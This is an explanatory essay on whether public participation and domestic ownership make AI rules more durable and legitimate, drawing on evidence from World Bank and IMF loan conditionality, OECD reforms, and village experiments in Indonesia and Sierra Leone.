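# Public participation and the durability and legitimacy of AI rules

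## What participation, ownership, durability and legitimacy mean here

Public participation in rule-making is the involvement of people outside government and the regulated firms in making a rule. At its weakest it means sending a written comment to an agency, and at its strongest it means casting a vote that binds the government. Governments have long used it in town planning and environmental regulation. More recently they have used it for artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier AI: the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. (European Union law has its own term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.)

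Some people think rules for advanced AI last longer and win more acceptance when the public helps make them and when a country designs them for itself. Others think public participation mostly delays or weakens them.

### The claim and its rival

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the history of social media to argue for public authorship. Platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, but publics still turned against them and asked why a handful of firms should control what everyone sees. The firms then risked losing users and facing heavier regulation. Abiri expects the same to happen with AI on a larger scale. People may resist a system that performs well if they do not recognise its rule-makers' right to make the rules, so voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on recognition as well as performance. The same premise supports the domestic half of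 the claim, because recognition forms within a particular political community, through institutions its members already trust, and a design that convinces people in one country may not convince people in another. Supporters can also cite the finding that the success of reforms attached to foreign loans depends on domestic politics.

The case against relying on public participation starts from expertise and speed. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, favours a mixed approach but sets out the main arguments for this view, which are that majorities do not settle scientific questions, that popular accounts of AI swing between doom and utopia, and that the technology moves faster than deliberation can. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, argues more generally that the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution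 where preferences conflict. Critics of American regulation add that procedure paralyses agencies. People can hold these views without contempt for voters. They argue that an elected legislature already represents voters, and that a rule delayed by two years protects nobody in the meantime.

The two views are more compatible than their holders tend to think. Participation could delay most rules, stop some from passing and leave the rest more durable. Any test therefore has to count the rules that never passed as well as those that did.

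### Forms of participation, ranked by power

The standard ranking of public participation is the eight-rung ladder in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She drew on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, some of which she had advised. On the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials merely educate or "cure" the participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and speak but not decide. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, they have a growing share of the decision. Arnstein calls participation without that share "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

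Five forms of participation matter most for rules. The first is comment, which lets people respond to a draft by a deadline. In the United States, federal agencies keep the decision, but the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to publish a proposed rule, accept written comments and respond to significant objections before they issue the final text, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains.

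In a consultation, officials ask people for their views through surveys, hearings or meetings, and can do so before a draft exists. Arnstein called consultation on its own a sham because it gives no assurance that anyone will consider the answers. A "public" consultation may actually be a stakeholder consultation, which involves organised interests and experts and may include few or no ordinary citizens.

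Negotiation lets outsiders bargain over the text and refuse to sign it, which roughly matches what Arnstein calls partnership. It gives real power only to those with a seat in the negotiation, and seats tend to go to organisations.

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. France's climate convention of 2019, which Ter-Minassian describes, had 150 members and matched them to the population on six traits, including age, education and region. By the end, members know far more than a typical commenter does, but they usually cannot decide anything. By Arnstein's test, an assembly that only advises ranks no higher than placation, where citizens can advise indefinitely but officials keep the right to judge the advice.

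A binding vote lets the public decide, but only on the question as written, so whoever drafts the question still controls the agenda. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe similar control by AI companies, which tend to ask the public for quick input on narrow matters and seldom involve it in defining the problem.

This ordering is loose. A comment process with an enforceable duty to respond may constrain an agency more than an assembly whose report a minister can shelve. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) uses the standard that citizens should hold part of the decision, have some say over the agenda and stay involved for months or years. Even a referendum fails this standard, because voters decide only once.

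Domestic ownership, which is separate from participation, is the degree to which a country's own government and political groups chose a reform, designed it and accept responsibility for it. Ownership is high but participation is absent when a cabinet drafts an AI law, wins over its coalition partners and defends the result in parliament without consulting citizens. If a ministry instead copies a foreign statute to please a trading partner and then holds well-attended hearings in every province, there is wide participation but little ownership, because nobody in government would have chosen the law. The finding about foreign loans concerns governments and political groups, so it supports the case for ownership but provides little evidence about hearings.

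### Legitimacy, perceived and normative

Perceived legitimacy is whether people accept that a rule was made in the right way and that they ought to obey it, even if they dislike its content. Normative legitimacy is whether the process used to make the rule actually justifies imposing it, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

The perceived sense of legitimacy goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it, and that this belief produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. The durability claim comes from this idea. However, Weber was writing about whole political orders, and applying his view to a single statute on AI models requires a further argument.

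Perceived and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that orderly legal form raised perceived legitimacy among respondents in China even for online censorship, with no rights guarantees or independent courts behind it. (Cues of fair treatment, such as voice and neutrality, had a larger effect.) Few democratic theories would consider such censorship normatively legitimate. Conversely, a legislature can debate a tax for a year, explain it and pass it, and half the country may still think it illegitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades AI governance arrangements from strong to failing on criteria that would let such a law rate as strong. It looks for democratic authorisation through deliberation and for reasons that people of different outlooks could accept, but does not consider popularity. An arrangement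 fails when private actors exercise something like government authority with neither democratic authorisation nor accountability to the people affected.

A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, and the answers worth having come from people who lost the argument. No survey settles the normative question.

Political scientists trace legitimacy to who decides, how the process runs and what it produces. Scharpf drew two kinds of legitimacy from Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people. Government by the people has input legitimacy because binding decisions express the people's own preferences, so people can regard the law as self-imposed. Government for the people has output legitimacy because decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone or through markets. Both are meant to justify a moral duty to obey decisions that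 one would not have chosen.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput to input and output legitimacy. Throughput is the quality of the process that turns public demands into policy. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They note that scholars often assume good results can offset thin participation and popular approval can offset poor results. They point out that a good process can't make up for thin participation or poor results, although a bad process can cast doubt on both participation and results.

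A committee of engineers that writes a sound safety standard relies on output for its legitimacy. This is awkward with frontier AI, because the main evidence of success would be the absence of an accident. Schmidt and Wood consider the quality of the process indispensable when results cannot be determined in the short run, and AI rules seem to be a clear case.

### Four measures of durability

Durability has four parts: whether a rule stays on the books, whether it takes effect on time, whether it keeps its main duties and whether anyone enforces it.

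A legislature can postpone an AI act's start by two years, or remove its duty to commission audits, without repealing it. A regulator can leave the text unchanged and never open a case. Counting only repeals would classify all of these rules as durable, so timing, content and enforcement each need a separate assessment.

Whether a rule's duties appear to have lasted depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing today's text with the enacted text shows what opponents removed after passage, but it misses any earlier dilution, meaning the weakening of a rule's duties to win agreement. To detect that, we have to start from an early draft. Dilution also distorts the other measures, because a rule that requires little of anyone attracts little opposition and may last for that reason alone. No AI rule made since 2023 has a five-year record yet, so survival alone is weak evidence.

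### Why a rule might last, and why it might not

The simplest way participation could help is by giving rule-makers better information. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead. A rule that fits the facts needs less revision later. How much this applies to AI depends on the question. People who have lost a benefit to an automated decision know things that no regulator knows, but few people have local knowledge that would help set a capability threshold for a frontier model.

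Public commitment discourages parties from turning against a text, because a company or campaign group that endorsed it in front of witnesses looks foolish, or worse, if it attacks the text a year later. The *Co-Governance* chapter quotes Peggy Flynn, city manager of Petaluma, California, who recalled that participants in a local exercise supported one another even without consensus on the projects. This is one official's memory of a favorable case, and firms with billions at stake may be willing to look foolish.

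A rule also needs people who will defend it when a new government takes office. Participation might bring those people together, particularly if it continues after the rule is adopted. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, more than 14,000 residents a year helped to decide how to spend over a tenth of the city's budget. Citizen groups then monitored how officials carried out the previous year's decisions, which gave them a continuing reason to watch for backsliding. Members of a one-off assembly have no similar reason to stay involved, and people who sent comments have never met. Negotiation is probably better at keeping defenders organised, because it involves organisations whose staff and members remain after the talks end.

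Greater compliance is the oldest of the proposed mechanisms, but it is unclear how well it applies to AI. Scharpf expects people to comply with laws they regard as their own. Abiri relies on Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities listen and explain, but he does not test this on AI rules. A rule on frontier models binds a few companies, so the public has nothing to obey. If public acceptance helps such a rule survive, it probably does so through elections and political pressure.

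Delay is the most obvious drawback of public participation. Each round of hearings takes months, during which the technology changes and opponents organise. Participation can also let those opponents take control of the process. Ordinary commenters rarely have the time or skill for technical engagement, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* concludes that repeat players who can pay for it dominate American comment processes. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency advances the interests of the groups it oversees instead of the public's. The *Co-Governance* chapter stresses that industry input alone is not capture, and regulators often need that input. The danger is that the participants are mostly lobbyists and the agency can then say that it consulted everyone.

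Bargaining can dilute recommendations, and so can the government that receives them. The French president promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", but the 2021 law weakened several of the main ones.

Breaking a promise of that kind does its own harm, because participation raises expectations. Arnstein reports that officials in New Haven, Connecticut, presented a finished grant proposal to a hostile meeting, took a show of hands on items such as a health clinic and called it participation in planning. Residents had seen similar exercises before and went on to demand control of the programme. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing" in AI governance, meaning consultation staged for appearance, and expects it to lower acceptance once people recognise it. A failed exercise could therefore leave a rule weaker than a closed process would have.

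### The selection problem

Even if rules made with participation last longer, participation might not produce more lasting rules, because fewer might be enacted. In an invented example, a closed process enacts 80 of 100 proposed AI rules, and 40 survive five years. A participatory process enacts 40 of the same 100, and 30 survive five years. The survival rate rises from 50% to 75%, but the number of surviving rules falls from 40 to 30.

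Even the higher rate does not necessarily mean that participation strengthened anything. Here, a proposal is sturdy if it would last under either process, and fragile if it would collapse after a closed one. Two different explanations fit the participatory figures.

| | Closed process | Participation only filters | Participation strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules enacted | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Sturdy rules among them | 40 | 30 | 20 |
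| Fragile rules among them | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Fragile rules that participation makes last | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rules surviving five years | 40 | 30 | 30 |

In the filtering story, participation blocks 30 fragile rules and 10 sturdy ones and improves none. In the strengthening story, it halves the number of rules regardless of quality, then strengthens ten of the remaining rules that would otherwise have failed. An observer who sees only that 40 rules were enacted and 30 survived cannot tell which happened. This is the selection problem. Participatory processes may be used for, or may let through, only the rules that would have lasted anyway.

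Selection can also begin before the first meeting. Officials who want to avoid conflict may invite the public in only on easy subjects, which makes participation look better than it is, while those who need political cover may do so only on the most divisive subjects, which makes it look worse than it is.

Forty rules that firms prepare for and legislators then abandon waste a good deal of money and trust, so filtering out most of them early does some good. Whether that outweighs the loss of ten rules depends on what those ten would have prevented, which survival rates don't measure.

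Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by randomly choosing which proposals go through the participatory process. This is feasible for small local projects but hard to imagine for national AI laws. For those laws, the best available evidence is a detailed account of what participants changed in the text and whether those provisions survived later attempts to remove them.

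## Reforms attached to World Bank and IMF loans

In 1979, the World Bank began lending to governments in return for policy changes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their payments abroad, had attached conditions to its loans since at least 1952. Evaluators have followed hundreds of these reforms, and their work provides much of the support for the idea that reforms fail without domestic ownership.

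### How a conditional loan works

The Bank's conditional loans, called adjustment loans, supported policy changes instead of paying for roads and dams. A government agreed to a list of reforms, such as lowering tariffs or privatising state companies, and often had to carry out some of them before the Bank approved the loan. The Bank then released the money in instalments, called tranches, as the government met the remaining conditions. The average loan had about 45 conditions.

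Governments could miss many of the conditions on these loans and still get the money. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programs?*, Dollar and Svensson (1998) report that almost all adjustment loans were paid out in full. In the 1980s the World Bank lent Zambia $212 million through four such loans and cancelled less than 2% of the total, although its own evaluators later judged that three of the four had failed. One explanation, which Dollar and Svensson take from Paul Mosley and colleagues, is that the Bank also wanted to keep borrowers from defaulting on earlier loans. A government with no interest in reform could therefore start one, collect the money and let the reform lapse. The economist Paul Collier observed that African governments almost never turned down such an offer.

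By the late 1990s many people at the Bank doubted that a lender could buy reform from an unwilling government. Joseph Stiglitz, then its chief economist, argued in a 1998 lecture that effective change "cannot be imposed from outside". *Ownership and Conditionality* (Branson and Hanna 2000), a paper for the Bank's evaluation department, quotes him with approval.

### What predicted success

*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000), the published version of the 1998 draft, is the best-known test. It covers 220 reform programmes backed by loans that ended between 1980 and 1995.

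Dollar and Svensson judged whether programmes had succeeded by the verdicts of the Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which answers to the Bank's board and not to its managers. The evaluators asked whether a reform had achieved its larger aim, such as freer trade, rather than only counting the conditions a government had met. About a third of the programmes failed. Dollar and Svensson had nearly complete data on domestic politics and the Bank's own work for 182 loans.

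| Average | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff-weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |

They then estimated how much each political variable changed the chance of success, holding the others constant. A recently elected government that launched a reform had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had already held power for 13 years. On average, an election raised the chance of success by about 20 percentage points, whether or not the country was ethnically divided. Government crises lowered the chance, as did a leader's time in office, at least for the first 15 years or so. Success was most likely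 at moderate levels of ethnic and linguistic division and became less likely at high levels.

With these variables alone, Dollar and Svensson could classify 75% of the programmes correctly. But predicting success every time would have been correct for about 64% of the loans in the table.

The effect of the lender's effort is harder to interpret. Failed loans received almost 50% more supervision than successful ones, so a simple regression makes supervision look harmful. Dollar and Svensson suspected that the causation ran the other way, because staff put extra weeks into loans that were already going wrong. To check, they used the country's region, population and income per head, which affect how much staff time a loan gets but should not directly affect whether the reform succeeds. The Bank put more preparation into loans to small, poor countries, for instance, and none of these characteristics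 predicted success once the political variables were in the model. Dollar and Svensson then used only the variation in staff time that these characteristics explained and found no relationship, across 179 loans, between success and either preparation or supervision.

They found no evidence that effort helps, but their results don't rule it out. The estimated effect of supervision shrank by about 40% while its margin of error almost tripled, so the true effect could still be fairly large in either direction.

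Dollar and Svensson concluded that the Bank should use adjustment loans "to identify reformers not to create them", even if that meant lending less. *Country Ownership of Reform Programs and the Implications for Conditionality*, by Omotunde Johnson, describes similar findings about IMF programmes from a 2003 study by Ivanova and colleagues. A country with perfect political stability and no special interests in parliament had a 96% chance of carrying out its programme. Neither the IMF's staff effort nor the extent of its conditions made a material difference, though Ivanova and colleagues cautioned against drawing firm conclusions.

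### From domestic politics to lasting rules

None of these variables measures ownership. Dollar and Svensson knew whether a government had been elected and how long it had been in office, but not whether its ministers wanted the reform. Domestic politics clearly matters in their data. The explanation that committed governments make reforms last is a further claim, and it has several gaps.

Researchers who tried to measure ownership directly usually did so after the outcome was known. In 1993 Johnson and Wasty (a different Johnson) scored 81 World Bank loans to 38 countries on who had initiated the reform, how convinced officials were, how firmly leaders had backed it and how hard the government had tried to build support. Ownership strongly predicted the outcome in 73% of cases, and the commitment of political leaders mattered most. However, a rater who knows that a programme collapsed can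 easily remember its ministers as unenthusiastic. Johnson and Wasty warned of the circular argument of inferring from a programme's success or failure whether the government had owned it. Tsikata's *Owning Economic Reforms* (2001) makes the same criticism of this research generally, and adds that it tends to assess governments and ignore the people the reforms are meant to benefit.

Elections and political stability are also poor measures of public participation. Someone who votes for a party may have no idea that it will cut tariffs. Conversely, Uganda's government under President Museveni kept political parties out of power but still set up a national forum in 1987 to debate economic reform. An open conference on trade in 1989 helped change public opinion. Ghana fits the statistical pattern even less well. Jerry Rawlings seized power in 1981, and a small economic team ran his government's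 early reforms. Tsikata judges that the government had a high degree of ownership over them. Reform became harder after the multiparty elections of 1992, and the country backslid later in the decade.

Even a large parliamentary majority does not establish ownership. In July 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, took responsibility for a bailout agreement that he said he did not believe in. In *IMF Conditionality and the Local Ownership of Reforms*, Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2019) consider it the least owned of the three Greek bailouts, although they note that parliament ratified it with 222 of 300 votes, more than either of the earlier two received.

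The outcome measure is a separate problem for the durability claim, because the Bank's evaluators judged a programme when the loan ended. If a government privatised a company on schedule and renationalised it six years later, the programme would still count as a success. Completing a programme shows that a reform took effect, which is only one of the four parts of durability.

Branson and Hanna come closer to measuring persistence because they reanalysed the same data to follow countries across successive loans. A programme was 10% more likely to succeed if the country had completed at least one satisfactory adjustment loan in the previous three years, and 21.5% more likely if all its loans in that period had been satisfactory. Many countries had long runs of success. In Madagascar and Tanzania, a run of success ended in failure and a pause in lending, which Branson and Hanna take as a sign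 that the government had abandoned the programme for a time. They suggest that past success may indicate present ownership. But it may equally reflect competent officials or a calm decade, and inferring ownership from success is the circular reasoning that Johnson and Wasty warned about.

Ghana's value-added tax is one of the few cases where the sequence of events shows the role of consultation. The government introduced the tax in 1995 with little warning or discussion, and withdrew it after civil disturbances. It then held consultations, ran a much broader information campaign and brought the tax back three years later. The second attempt also had a lower rate, which Tsikata gives as 10%, down from the 15% originally proposed. A smaller tax might have provoked less anger even without consultation. Supporters of participation can correctly point out that the closed process produced a tax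 that failed almost at once, and critics that the open one took three years and ended with a rate a third lower.

### Whether conditions crowd ownership out

Some economists believe that loan conditions destroy a country's ownership of its reforms. Stiglitz thought that imposed conditions weaken a government's incentive to develop its own analytical skills and its confidence in using them. Tsikata, drawing on ten African case studies by Devarajan and colleagues, explains that when lenders keep checking whether a country has met their conditions, its citizens get the impression that foreigners imposed the reforms, even if the government wanted them. A long list of conditions also makes policy debate so complicated that domestic groups struggle to take part, as happened to some extent in Ghana in the late 1980s.

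Konstantinidis and Reinsberg model a version in which the government is unsure whether a reform will be beneficial in the long run, and draws conclusions from the loan terms because the lender understands the economics better. If the lender offers a large reward and insists on close control, the government may infer that the reform has little appeal of its own. It then does what it must to receive the money and loses whatever interest it had in making the reform work.

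To test this, the paper defines ownership as how closely a programme resembles what the country would have chosen without it. It estimates that alternative with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries built to track the borrower before the loan. This avoids asking raters to guess years later how ministers felt. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and it describes its evidence, which includes the eurozone bailouts of Cyprus, Greece, Ireland and Portugal, as only illustrative. It also cites a 2010 experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman as evidence that home-grown rules change behaviour more than transplanted ones. An experiment can rule out many rival explanations, but the participants in this one chose rules for themselves, whereas a finance ministry chooses rules for millions of other people.

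There are several objections to the crowding-out argument. A government that wants reform but faces powerful opponents can blame the lender, or accept conditions that its successors would find hard to break. Dollar and Svensson thought this was the best justification for conditional loans, but they could not test it because they had no comparable reforms without loans. The African case studies also suggest that conditional money can help during rapid reform and becomes a nuisance later. If conditions reliably crowded out ownership, and ownership drove success, failed programmes should have had more conditions than successful ones, but they had 44 on average and successful ones had 45. These counts don't measure how intrusive each condition was, so they are evidence against only the crudest form of the argument.

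The Bank also tried giving borrowers more control. Under a scheme for African countries in the late 1990s, some governments could decide when to carry out each group of reforms and collect the matching payment. According to Branson and Hanna, growth in income per head rose by 3.5 percentage points in the countries that received one fixed payment at the start and flexible ones afterwards, the largest rise of any group. But the groups were tiny, and the Bank had offered this flexibility to governments it already considered credible reformers.

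### What the lenders did next

In January 1999 the Bank launched the Comprehensive Development Framework, based on the view that outsiders cannot import or impose policy reform and that governments should work with local communities, businesses and civil society. Branson and Hanna expected broad participation to strengthen ownership on both sides. But they admitted that ownership is hard to assess and that interviewing a few political leaders would miss most of the people whose support a reform needs.

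Later that year the Bank and the IMF began asking poor countries that wanted debt relief or cheap loans to write national poverty-reduction strategies in consultation with civil society. The lenders had in effect made ownership a condition of the loan. A government that needed the money had a strong incentive to hold the required meetings and write the strategy it thought the lenders wanted.

Evaluation offices at both institutions reviewed the strategies in 2004. The Bank's evaluators found that the process had helped most in countries where government leadership was already strong, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the process from that of the leadership. The IMF's evaluators found that consultation had prompted little real debate about alternative economic policies outside official circles. People had much more opportunity to discuss spending on schools and clinics than to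 question the budget targets that determined how much money was available.

The Paris Declaration of 2005 extended the principle to aid in general. Donors and developing countries promised that developing countries would lead their own development policies, and they set 13 targets for 2010, of which they met one. The ownership target was about whether a country had a workable national strategy linked to its budget, and a finance ministry could write such a strategy without consulting anyone.

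### Reforms in richer countries

Loans complicate all this evidence because it is hard to tell what a government that needs money would have chosen freely. *The political economy of reform* (Tompson, 2009) examines reforms that had no lender behind them. It is a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. It compares 20 attempts to change pensions, labour markets or product markets in ten countries, with one broadly successful attempt and one less successful one from each. Tompson scored each attempt from 0 to 5 according to whether the government adopted the reform and carried it out, and whether further progress followed.

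The more successful reforms took a little over two years on average to prepare and adopt, not counting years of earlier debate. Several of the failed reforms were rushed. Preparation time had a statistically significant correlation of 0.55 with the outcome score, but it was measured on a scale with only three steps: under three months, three months to a year, and over a year. The correlation can therefore show that rushing is dangerous, but not that three years is better than eighteen months. Long deliberation over German shop hours, Dutch rents and Mexican labour law produced little or no reform.

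Tompson also concludes that consultation and clear public explanation make reversals less common. Sweden's government cut sickness insurance in 1991 and presented the change as a financial necessity. Pressure to undo the cut grew as the public finances recovered, and it was later reversed. Later Swedish reforms, which the government justified by the social harm of keeping people out of work, were still going well when he wrote. Tompson's conclusion is plausible, but he did not score reversals separately. He gave reforms that were adopted and then reversed the same implementation score as reforms that were never carried out, so the conclusion depends on individual cases and earlier research.

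The scores give weaker support for participation and ownership than the text does. Tompson calls ownership one of the best-supported hypotheses, but its correlation with success across all 20 cases is 0.38, which he does not mark as significant. He also does not mark the correlations for formal negotiation with unions and employers (0.44) or the use of consensus-building bodies (0.22). Yet he marks the 0.36 correlation for lobbying by a reform's likely winners, so the markings are an unreliable guide to these mid-range correlations. A united government (0.68) and a clear election mandate (0.60) correlated more strongly with success. These figures are only a rough check on the case studies, because there are so few cases and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they scored the causes.

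The OECD study also uses "ownership" in a narrower sense, which requires only an identifiable person, group or institution behind the reform, so one determined minister is enough. Its findings on mandates are closer to a measure of public consent. Reforms with a clear mandate scored 4.4 on average, those with a vague or contested one 3.3 and those with none 1.7. Mandates mattered most for pensions and labour markets, which affect nearly everyone. For technical reforms of a single sector, such as Swedish postal services, Tompson found that public understanding was unlikely to be decisive. Rules on frontier AI, which are technical and bind a few companies, may resemble the postal reform more than the pension reforms.

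Governments also made large concessions to get agreement on the pension reforms that succeeded. They usually exempted current pensioners, and in France and Italy they phased in the changes so slowly that most voters at the time would avoid the full effects. The reforms may therefore have succeeded partly because they were diluted rather than because of consultation.

In these cases, governments mainly consulted stakeholders such as unions and employers' bodies. Tompson found that this worked best when the government could credibly threaten to act alone if talks failed. He also warns that unions tend to represent older industrial workers and that employers' bodies represent existing firms, which leaves the government to speak for everyone else. In 1993 the French government discussed a new employment contract for young people at length with the unions but failed to explain it to the young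 people who would have to work under it, and the reform collapsed.

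## Village projects where residents chose or voted

The studies of foreign loans never fully separated ownership from the other things that help a government succeed. Village projects are small and numerous enough for researchers to run experiments on them. The World Bank (2012) put its spending on local participatory projects at $85 billion over ten years. In a typical project, residents help choose what a grant will pay for, such as a road or latrines, and often help build and maintain it.

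### Rural water projects

Some of the earlier evidence compared projects without random assignment. Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995), in *Does Participation Improve Performance?*, examined 121 rural water projects and concluded that greater participation by the intended water users directly improved results. They turned subjective judgements of participation into scores and argued that these scores were cardinal, meaning that a step from 2 to 3 represents about as much extra participation as a step from 5 to 6. Averages and regressions would mean little if the scores were not cardinal.

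Sceptics also worried about halo effects. A rater who knows that a village's pump works may assume the villagers participated keenly, the same hindsight problem as in the ratings of ownership. Isham and colleagues concluded that the halo effect did not seem to inflate the scores much.

Causation might also run the other way, because people have more reason to join a project that is going well. To check, Isham and colleagues used instrumental variables, outside factors like those in Dollar and Svensson's later test of the Bank's staff time. They also used case studies and data on project timing. The timing data help because villagers who joined in before the water flowed cannot have been attracted by the finished supply.

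These checks make it less likely that good projects simply attracted participants. They do less to rule out the possibility that some other advantage of a village, such as a capable leader or trust between neighbours, produces both high participation and a working pump. An instrumental variable solves that problem only if it is unrelated to such advantages, which nobody can fully verify, but random assignment avoids it.

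### A vote or a meeting in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports what Olken believed was the first experiment to assign a political process at random. It covered 49 villages in three Indonesian provinces, all in a national programme that used money from a World Bank loan to pay for small infrastructure projects. Each village had to propose one general project and one that only women chose.

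Meetings in each hamlet, or section of the village, nominated candidate projects. In 32 villages, representatives then chose between them at village meetings. Anyone could attend, but most attendees were officials, neighbourhood heads and representatives of village groups. In the other 17 villages, Olken replaced the village meetings with a direct vote. The villages had an average population of 2,200. About 48 people attended a typical village meeting, while an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, took part in the direct votes.

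The vote made little difference to the kind of project chosen. Roads and bridges made up 59% of general projects in the villages that voted and 61% in those that held meetings. But people in the voting villages were much happier with the result. Across both projects, the share who thought the choice matched their wishes very much or somewhat was 21 percentage points higher, and satisfaction with the whole programme was 13 points higher. People in these villages were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute to construction, which nearly always meant labour.

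Results were less dramatic on the questions closest to perceived legitimacy. Respondents chose from four answers, which Olken converted into a scale from 0 to 1. The vote raised ratings of fairness by 0.06, and ratings of whether the project matched "the people's aspirations" by 0.05. The 21-point rise in people who felt that the project matched their wishes also amounts to only 0.06 on this scale, roughly the effect of a fifth of villagers each moving up one answer. Probably many people became slightly more positive, and few went from hostile to enthusiastic.

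A more democratic process tends to produce a different decision, so it is usually hard to tell whether people accept a decision because of how officials made it or because of its content. Olken's experiment largely separates the two, because satisfaction with the general project rose even though the types of project stayed the same. Both men and women became more satisfied with the general project, where everyone could vote, but only women became more satisfied with the women's project, which also suggests that the process mattered.

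The vote did change the projects in one respect, by tending to put general projects in smaller and more central hamlets. Olken therefore controlled for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet and whether it was the respondent's favourite. The effects on fairness, "aspirations" and overall satisfaction shrank by about 15% to 25% but did not disappear. This comes close to testing whether losers accept a decision, but the effects are averages across winners and losers and could hide a difference between them.

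Another possible explanation is that village leaders won the losers' support by offering them something in return. People in voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. One village head told Olken that he had planned to steer the money to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election. Because the project had to go to a vote, he persuaded Hamlet Four to support Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for Hamlet Four later. Olken thinks the process itself explains most of the effect, because only two respondents in the whole survey reported being offered something for their support. But a survey could easily miss a promise of a future road.

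The experiment also provides little evidence about delay. Every village had to submit two proposals whichever process it used, so neither process could block a decision. And because all the villages used some form of participation, the results do not show how people would have reacted to a project that outsiders imposed.

The experiment also could not measure durability, because Olken finished his survey before a separate forum decided which proposals to fund. The offers of labour were therefore only promises, and the forum funded only 12 of the 49 general projects. Olken cautions that satisfaction might fade over time. The effect on fairness fell with income, from about 0.13 in a village poorer than 90% of the sample to roughly zero in one richer than 90%. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so the goodwill seems to have been limited to this programme.

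### Eleven years in Sierra Leone

A project in Sierra Leone provides much better evidence about what lasts. In 2005 the government, with World Bank support, launched GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). The programme gave each village about $5,000, or $100 per household, for projects such as latrines, community centres and cement floors for drying crops. Facilitators spent a total of about six months with each village, helping it set up a development committee, which had to include women and young men, and training members to choose and manage projects democratically. GoBifo's designers hoped that these habits would continue after the money ran out. Of 236 communities, 118 were randomly assigned to the programme, and the rest received no help from it.

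Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, found better public facilities and more economic activity in the GoBifo villages after four years, but no lasting change in collective action, decision-making or the involvement of women and other marginalised groups. They had committed in advance to a plan for analysing the data. Without it, they explain, they could have used the same data to support two opposite and equally wrong accounts of how aid had affected local institutions.

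Casey, Glennerster and colleagues returned to all 236 communities in 2016 for *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023). The last two rows of the table give the programme's overall effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much communities normally differ from one another.

| | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Working public facilities out of 12, GoBifo villages | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Working public facilities out of 12, other villages | 2.7 | 2.5 |
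| Villages with a development committee, GoBifo | about 86% | about 60% |
| Villages with a development committee, others | 46% | 43% |
| Effect on infrastructure and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Effect on local institutions | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The facilities lasted much better than the organisations. GoBifo villages still had one more working facility than the others on average, but they had lost most of their lead in development committees and much of their lead in village bank accounts and written development plans. By 2016 they no longer received more visits from members of the ward committee, the lowest tier of elected government.

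The effect on institutions in 2016 was statistically significant, but Casey and colleagues think it is probably too small to matter much in practice. They also studied how villages responded when district councils offered $2,500 grants for local projects and required each village to nominate five people to lead its application. GoBifo villages ran their discussions much as the others did, and their applications were no better and no more likely to win. Before the results came in, 126 experts predicted on average that 36% of the villages outside the programme would apply, but 98% did. These villages could evidently organise themselves when they had a concrete reason to, so GoBifo may have had less to teach them than its designers assumed.

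The Ebola epidemic of 2014 was a harder test of local institutions. GoBifo villages were 4 percentage points more likely to have passed by-laws to control the disease, but 91% of the other villages had also passed them, and the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the short-run findings. Anderson and Magruder reanalysed the 2009 data with more sensitive methods and found several positive effects on institutions. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mvukiyehe and Van der Windt followed up a similar programme after eight years and found that some of the infrastructure had lasted, but they detected no effect on local institutions or living standards.

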